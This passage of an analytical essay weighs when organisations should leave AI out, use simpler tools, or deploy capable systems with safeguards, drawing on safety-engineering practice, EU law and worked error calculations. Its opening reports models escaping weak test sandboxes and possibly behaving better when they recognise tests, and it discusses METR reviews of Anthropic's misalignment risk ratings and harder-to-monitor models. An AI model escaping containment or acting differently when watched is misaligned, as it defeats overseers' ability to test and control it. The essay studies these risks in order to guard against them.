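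Anthropic isn't sure why the newer models behave better, though it suspects that training on respecting boundaries contributed. Without knowing exactly what reduced the rate, no one can promise that it will stay low in the next model. Models may also recognise a test and behave better during it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

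The researchers ran all the weak sandboxes inside a stronger one, so a model that escaped could not affect real systems. They relied on this fixed limit to keep the test safe. Anthropic similarly advises its customers that its instructions and checks are no substitute for configuring the sandbox correctly and fixing the sandbox's flaws.

### What the "low" risk ratings rest on

Anthropic also publishes an overall rating of the risk that its models will cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. In August 2026 it raised this rating from "very low" to "low" because the incidents in its cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Anthropic argues first that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as the ability to carry out a harmful plan unnoticed. Its monitoring and other safeguards come later in the argument.

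METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the rating in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or to training that makes models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

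The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review's publication, although it removed nothing. The reviewers therefore had reason to be polite, which makes their criticism more credible, but their agreement that the risk is low is weaker evidence than the same finding from an independent investigation would be.

METR had reached similar conclusions before. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR accepted that the risk of sabotage was low, partly because Claude Opus 4 had limited capabilities. In May 2026, it reviewed the risk that a model might automate research and so contribute to a catastrophe (METR, 2026). It found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, partly because of a small staff survey in which the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that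 the risk was very low, because later tests indicated that the model, Opus 4.6, could not do such research in key fields.

By November this reassurance was weaker. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low, this time for the models of July 2026. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

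Limited capability is a good reason to consider a model safe, because a model that cannot carry out a catastrophic plan needs no filter to stop it. But AI developers are working to make each model more capable than the last, and as this protection disappears, safeguards have to prevent more of the harm. Safeguards may also become less effective. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models are getting harder to oversee.

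The outside commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the risk of the newest model, Mythos 5.2, acting against people's intentions remains low. However, this rating concerns catastrophes. A model far too weak to cause one can still pay a false invoice or leak a customer's address, so a company that deploys it has to estimate those risks itself.

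## How to choose between the three

An organisation can leave AI out of a task, use something simpler, or deploy a capable system with safeguards. The hierarchy of controls ranks these options in that order, from most to least preferred. The ranking is a useful default, but the evidence for it is weaker than its wide use suggests, and it doesn't determine when a safeguard is good enough.

### Does the ranking deserve trust?

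CDC orders the hierarchy by "general effectiveness". Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022), in *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, compared that order with the results of 100 studies of 120 attempts to prevent accidents. Physical changes to machines and workplaces reduced injuries more than training, coaching or campaigns did, especially when the changes worked without anybody choosing to use them. Safety training did little by itself. Only about a third of the studies were high quality, but the overall pattern matches the hierarchy.

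The review counts elimination and substitution as engineering controls, so it supports preferring the top three levels of the hierarchy to the bottom two. It doesn't show that removing a hazard works better than guarding it, which is the comparison that matters most for AI. The case for removal rests mainly on reasoning. A system that isn't there cannot fail, so nobody has to foresee how it might.

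Product designers use a shorter version of the ranking: design the hazard out, guard against it, or warn people about it. According to In Compliance Magazine's *Navigating the “Safety Hierarchy”*, Ralph Barnett, an early supporter, said in 1985 that it was "born out of consensus, not research". Barnett pointed out that a car or an aircraft has hundreds of hazards that nobody can remove or guard, and that warnings on all of them would be too many for any to work. The article adds that manufacturers can't use the ranking to decide when a safer design costs too much or spoils the product.

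One of its examples is the green transformer boxes in American backyards and car parks. In the 1970s, small children crawled into boxes that workers had left unlocked. The manufacturers couldn't remove the high voltage, because the boxes exist to carry it. Instead, they made the boxes harder to open and added a warning label that they had tested for how well it frightened children. The article's writer knows of no child hurt since then by a box with the label, though the better locks may be much of the reason.

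Gas water heaters are a better example of why the ranking is useful. People spilled petrol near them, and the vapour reached the pilot light and exploded. The industry began with warning labels and a public information campaign. Four years later it also decided to enclose the pilot light and raise it off the floor. The whole effort took 17 years. Manufacturers following the ranking would have examined a redesign before they printed the labels, although the ranking couldn't have helped them work out what the redesign was worth.

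Green's *Safety Hierarchy* also calls the ranking a rule of thumb rather than a scientific principle, but defends its order. One reason is that warnings work worst when users see no danger, which is when they most need warning. A notice that an AI assistant makes mistakes has the same weakness, since a user who has just received a hundred correct answers has little reason to heed it.

The most detailed criticism of the hierarchy comes from hospitals. Clinical teams at four British hospitals looked for hazards in their own work, such as late treatment of sepsis and errors with medicines, and planned 42 measures against them. Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, classed 35 of the measures as administrative controls, six as engineering controls, one as substitution and none as elimination. The hierarchy treats administrative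 controls as weak, and they made up five out of six of the measures.

Liberati and colleagues suspect that the fault lies with the hierarchy. It puts all training on one level, whether it is a dull lecture or a realistic rehearsal with the whole team. It also doesn't account for whether a measure fits the hazard. If nurses don't know a procedure, teaching them may do more good than buying equipment. The hierarchy doesn't account for support from managers and respected doctors either, which can decide whether anybody still follows a measure a year later. Liberati and colleagues would prefer an unranked list of types of measure.

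These are good reasons not to apply the ranking mechanically, but the study didn't test whether any of the 42 measures made patients safer. The categories are also debatable. A trolley that keeps all the sepsis equipment together counted as an administrative control, although it is a physical object. The two researchers who sorted the measures at first disagreed about six of them.

Other specialists read similar findings as a criticism of hospitals. *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation* found that less than 7% of the recommendations from hospital incident investigations were "strong", and attributes this partly to investigators who lack training and focus on individual staff. The American Society of Safety Professionals' *PPE and the Hierarchy of Controls* (2024) reports that companies in industry similarly hand out protective equipment as a quick fix and never return to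 the permanent one. According to *Fall prevention through a systems approach*, England's health service has kept the hierarchy in its training for patient safety specialists, which 483 people completed.

AIHA, an association of industrial hygienists (specialists in controlling hazards at work), published a white paper in 2024 to meet the need for clearer guidance on the hierarchy of controls. Roberts (2024), in *New White Paper Discusses the Hierarchy of Controls*, explains that the paper treats the familiar five-level hierarchy as one of several versions, including others for extremely hazardous substances, machines and ergonomics. In all of them, keeping a hazard out of the workplace ranks above making changes later. Johnson (2024), in *The Hierarchy of Controls as a Risk Management Tool*, says the paper encourages specialists to think of controls at every level, combine several when a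 redesign has to wait, and compare their costs and benefits.

This concedes a good deal to the critics, because an organisation would now use the ranking to generate options, then compare them to decide. Liberati and colleagues also accept using the ranking to generate options. They cite a brainstorming method whose prompts overlap with the hierarchy's levels, and which led people to think of more measures and more varied ones. For AI, this means that an organisation should have to consider leaving the system out, and give a reason if it includes it, but it shouldn't decide on the ranking alone.

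### Who has to give the reason

Several laws already require an order or a comparison. They differ in how much somebody has to show and who has to show it.

| Rule | What it requires | Who must justify the choice |
|---|---|---|
| EU workplace directive (1989) | Avoid risks, tackle the rest at source, and replace dangerous things with less dangerous ones | The employer |
| British "reasonably practicable" test (1974) | Take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk | The employer, who must prove the point in a criminal trial |
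| EU chemicals regulation, REACH (2006) | For some listed substances, show that no suitable alternative exists and that the benefits outweigh the risks | The company that wants to use the substance |
| EU AI Act, Article 9(5) (2024) | Reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control what remains, then inform and train users | The provider of the high-risk system |

The workplace directive comes closest to the hierarchy of controls, and it applies when an employer brings in an AI system that could hurt its workers. It doesn't protect customers or benefit claimants, who bear most of the harm from a bad automated decision.

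Under the British test, an employer may refuse a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it takes far outweigh the risk it would prevent. The Court of Appeal set out this rough calculation in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a death in a mine. If a precaution would prevent €100,000 of harm on average, a cost of €120,000 is therefore a poor reason to leave it out. The European Commission complained that the test gave employers too much freedom, but the EU's Court of Justice rejected the complaint in 2007.

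REACH places the heaviest burden on the user. The solvent TCE is on its list, so a factory in the EU needs permission to degrease parts with it. The application must include an analysis of alternatives that covers their risks and their technical and economic feasibility. In a 2019 case that Sweden brought over lead pigments in paint, the EU's General Court held that an applicant has in principle not met the burden of proof if uncertainty remains about whether alternatives exist.

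Article 9(5) of the AI Act has nearly the same three steps as the product safety standard Guide 51, but it starts later than the hierarchy does, after someone has decided to build an AI system. It requires the provider to design risks out of "the high-risk AI system", but not to compare that system with a fixed rule or with having no system. The provider also judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and for most stand-alone systems no outside body checks that judgement before the system goes on sale.

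Article 9(5) does not apply yet either. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems built into other products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

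The same amendment added two bans, described in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent. The EU has therefore extended elimination by law while postponing the duty to design risks out of other systems. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" because they delay its demands without reducing them. People who want the demands met object instead to waiting another 16 months.

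American rules come closer to addressing whether to use AI at all. The AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that organisations consider viable non-AI alternatives, but it is voluntary, so nobody has to justify ignoring them. In *To AI or Not to AI*, a guide for public agencies from the Center for Democracy & Technology, Srinivasan and Laird (2025) object that the framework covers risk but leaves out cost, benefit and fit. That criticism is a little harsh, since the framework does mention alternatives, but agencies still have to work out the comparison for themselves.

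Srinivasan and Laird suggest that an agency start from a problem, list possible solutions, including some without any technology, and check whether the AI option has evidence that it works, good data and staff who can run it, and what its risks are. The agency would then compare that option with the others and publish its reasoning. Virginia already requires its agencies to determine that AI is the best of several options and to analyse the costs and benefits of the alternatives. TechTonic Justice's *Decision Guide for Considering AI Use* shortens the comparison to how the AI is better than what people do now.

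The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (June 2026), a memo by Nicole Ozer and Brady Hirsch, recommends that every US state ask this question first. They complain that too many leaders accept claims about AI's benefits and go straight to how to introduce it. Because states differ, the memo offers a choice of mechanisms instead of one model law, along with ways to hold agencies to the process. The burden would fall on the agency, as in Virginia, but only in states that adopt the idea. It may also come late, since 59% of state and local government employees in a 2024 survey cited in the memo said their agency had already made an AI application available.

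A burden of proof can turn into paperwork that merely confirms a decision somebody has already made. Engineers call this "paper safety", and Feakins and colleagues describe it as a known failing of safety cases, which Britain's nuclear industry has had to present since 1965. Analyses also use money that could be spent on other kinds of safety, an objection Elvik raised to Vision Zero. A full analysis of alternatives would be excessive for a spell-checker, but it is reasonable when an agency uses a system to decide who gets benefits, because the agency chooses the system and the claimants bear its mistakes.

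### A comparison in numbers

Suppose an office makes 10,000 decisions a year. Its staff make 200 serious errors, a simple rule would make 150, and a capable AI system would make 80. But the AI system might also fail all at once, for example after a faulty update, and get another 3,000 cases wrong before anyone stopped it.

If the chance of such a failure in a given year is p, the system makes 80 + 3,000p errors a year on average. It beats the rule only if

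80 + 3,000p < 150, so p < 70/3,000, or about 2.3%

The system makes fewer errors on average than the staff if p is below 120/3,000, or 4%. At a 3% chance of failure, it makes an average of 170 errors a year. An office that compared it only with its staff would buy it, and would never learn that the rule makes 20 fewer errors.

The rule could also fail suddenly, because one mistake in it affects every case it covers. If it had a 0.5% yearly chance of getting 3,000 cases wrong, that would add 15 errors to its yearly average, and the threshold for the capable system would rise to 2.8%. But a short rule is much easier to test in advance than a large model.

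The size of the sudden failure matters as much as its likelihood, and the office has more control over the size. The office handles about 40 cases per working day, so a failure that causes 3,000 wrong decisions has gone unnoticed for 15 weeks.

| Wrong decisions before somebody stops the system | Highest yearly chance at which it beats the rule | Highest yearly chance at which it beats the staff |
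|---|---|---|
| 3,000 (15 weeks) | 2.3% | 4% |
| 1,000 (5 weeks) | 7% | 12% |
| 200 (1 week) | 35% | 60% |

If an experienced employee rechecks a few decisions every Friday and can switch the system off, the capable system is the better choice unless it is very unreliable. This weekly check works for a failure that affects every case. But if the system starts to reject only applicants with foreign diplomas, a small sample could miss the problem for months.

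Refusing the capable system may also send people elsewhere. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 cases would go to a rival whose unguarded system gets 3% of them wrong. The office would handle the other 8,000 with its rule, which has an error rate of 1.5%:

8,000 × 0.015 + 2,000 × 0.03 = 120 + 60 = 180 errors

The capable system is now the better choice if 80 + 3,000p is less than 180, which raises the threshold from 2.3% to 3.3%. Displacement matters here but isn't decisive, since the threshold rises by only one percentage point when a fifth of the cases go to a rival twice as error-prone as the rule. If only 500 cases moved, the threshold would be 2.6%. Displacement matters more if the rival can also fail suddenly. With a 5% yearly chance of getting all its 2,000 cases wrong, the rival would add 100 errors on average, and the threshold would be 6.7%. An office that uses this argument needs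 to know how many people would move and how the rival performs.

### Failures that nobody can undo or predict

The calculation treats 3,000 errors in one bad year as no worse than 70 extra errors a year for 43 years. That is reasonable for parking fines, which the office can refund, but wrong if each error does more harm in a sudden failure, perhaps because thousands of appeals arrive together and people lose their homes while they wait. If each error in the sudden failure does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold falls from 2.3% to 0.23%.

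Averages are a poor guide when one failure would be permanent and ruinous. An office that accepts a 2.3% chance of sudden failure each year has about a 37% chance of at least one such failure in 20 years (1 − 0.977^20). Good years can make up for a failure that the office survives and repairs, but not for one that destroys something irreplaceable. When a failure could do that, the office should ask how likely it is to ever happen, and whether it can be made impossible.

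Irreversible harm doesn't always count against AI, though, because the existing procedure may also do permanent harm. Human drivers cause fatal crashes too, for example. In such cases, the office has to compare AI with the existing procedure, and leaving AI out is not automatically the cautious choice.

The yearly chance of failure is also hard to estimate. To be 95% confident that it is below 2.3%, an office would need about 130 years without a failure (3/0.023, by the same rule of thumb as for tests of AI agents). Pooling one year of records from 130 offices wouldn't solve this if they all used the same model, because one faulty update could affect all of them at once. A supplier that quotes a precise figure for such a rare event is therefore relying on assumptions, and the buyer should ask what they are.

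Without an estimate, the office can compare how much it would regret each choice. If it picks the rule and the capable system would have worked, it makes 70 avoidable errors that year. If it picks the capable system and the system fails, it makes 3,080 errors, 2,930 more than with the rule, so the comparison favours the rule. But anybody can imagine a disaster for any option, including the rule, so an office that always avoided the largest regret would never change anything. The method is best kept for failures that specialists consider plausible but nobody can measure.

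The office can often decide without knowing the chance of a sudden failure. It can run a pilot in which the capable system makes only 500 of the 10,000 decisions, which limits a sudden failure to 500 cases. It can also use the rule for a year while it learns from other people's experience, accepting 70 errors. Waiting leaves it free to adopt the system later and avoids the risk of 3,000 wrong decisions that it could not undo.

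### What favours each option

The comparison depends on how many ordinary errors the capable system prevents, how large and lasting a sudden failure could be, and where the cases go if the organisation refuses the system.

| Option | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|
| Leave AI out | The task is unnecessary, or staff already do it well enough. A failure could be severe and permanent, and no fixed limit would contain it. Nobody else would take over the cases with something worse. |
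| Use something simpler | A rule or small model prevents most of the errors that the capable system would. The information fits in a form or a table. The people affected need to see the reason for a decision and challenge it. |
| Deploy a capable system with safeguards | Simpler methods do clearly worse. Fixed limits keep the largest loss affordable. Staff would notice a failure soon and could reverse it. Refusal would leave people with a more harmful procedure or provider. |

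When these conditions conflict, the organisation should first consider the largest possible loss. If fixed limits keep that loss tolerable, even an uncertain chance of failure may be acceptable, and the organisation can choose based on ordinary error rates. Otherwise, a small improvement in those rates is a poor reason to accept the system.

### Welfare-fraud scoring

During the COVID-19 pandemic, California's Employment Development Department bought an AI system to detect fraudulent benefit claims. Srinivasan and Laird report that the system led to 1.1 million claims being invalidated, more than half of them legitimate. This is the sudden failure from the example, but with over half a million victims, and back payments come too late for any who have already lost their homes.

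An agency should not score claimants for fraud, because nearly every condition weighs against using a capable system. The data fit in a table, and with such data complicated models seldom predict people's lives much better than simple ones. Claimants need to understand a decision in order to appeal it. If the agency declines to use a system, no rival can investigate claimants in its place. Amsterdam's carefully built model was hardly better than its caseworkers.

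The agency still has to deal with fraud and mistakes. A fixed check can catch the kinds that can be clearly defined, such as a declared income that doesn't match tax records. A person should review each mismatch before the agency acts against the claimant, since the records may be wrong too. For other kinds, the agency can investigate fewer people and choose some of them at random. The random cases show how common fraud is and provide a baseline for any future model.

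A live trial could change this conclusion if a model led to clearly fewer needless investigations than both caseworkers and random choice. Even then, the agency should limit how many people the model can flag in a week, and a flag should never stop a payment by itself. California's errors did so much damage because the department denied people their benefits. With a limit of 20 flags a week and payments that continue, a model whose flags were all wrong for 15 weeks would cause at most 300 needless investigations.

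Article 9(5) will require a company that sells such a model in the EU to design risks out, but only from December 2027. That paragraph will not require an agency to ask whether it needs the model.

### The email-and-payments assistant

The company that wants its invoices paid has a good simpler option in the workflow where a language model copies details into a form and ordinary software checks them and pays. The model still does the tedious part, reading hundreds of differently formatted invoices, so the company keeps most of the benefit. The model can no longer make payments, which was its most dangerous ability. Displacement doesn't arise, because the company controls the account.

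The company might still want the assistant to handle everything, including unusual invoices that the form rejects. Suppose this would save €15,000 a year compared with the workflow. Nobody can say how often a criminal will get a false invoice past the assistant, because criminals adapt. But the bank's limit of 20 payments a day of €500 each caps the loss at €10,000 a day. If a clerk compares payments with orders every evening and can stop the assistant at once, each successful attack costs at most €10,000, and the company still saves money overall as long as it suffers fewer than three attacks every two years. If the clerk checks only once a month, an attacker has about 21 working days and can take €210,000. The saving then covers no more than one attack in 14 years.

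A medium-sized company can afford the risk of letting the assistant pay if it has both the cap and the daily check, and a company with many unusual invoices might reasonably take that risk. If either safeguard is missing, the company should use the workflow. Most companies probably should anyway, because letting the assistant pay saves little more and the daily check uses up some of that saving. The law won't affect the choice, because paying suppliers is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses.

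### Releasing a frontier model

No simple rule could replace a new frontier model, so the developer's nearest substitutes are an older model, which it can keep selling, and limited access for customers it has checked. The decision depends mostly on what the new model can do with its safeguards off. If thorough tests show that the model couldn't give serious help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack, the worst loss is limited, and releasing it with ordinary safeguards is reasonable. Customers then have to make their own comparison for their tasks, as the company with the invoices does.

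If the model can do such things, the largest possible loss is enormous and permanent, and nothing caps the harm from dangerous knowledge the way a payment limit caps a financial loss. Nobody can estimate the chance of such a loss well enough to compare it with a threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, but doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. The developer should restrict the model to vetted customers or withhold it, unless it can show that its safeguards withstand determined attackers. It should not publish the weights, because keeping the model on its own servers lets it switch the model off if an unexpected danger appears, which makes the decision at least partly reversible.

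The displacement argument is stronger here than in the other two cases, because rivals build similar models. How much withholding a model achieves depends on how far behind they are. The developer usually knows this better than outsiders and should have to show its evidence, just as a chemical company has to show that no suitable alternative exists.

Developers now mostly decide for themselves whether the risk of a release is acceptable. Their judgment should not be enough, because a developer earns money from the release while the rest of the world shares the risk of a catastrophe. Someone outside the company should check the evidence before the release, with access to the model and the right to publish the result without the company's permission.
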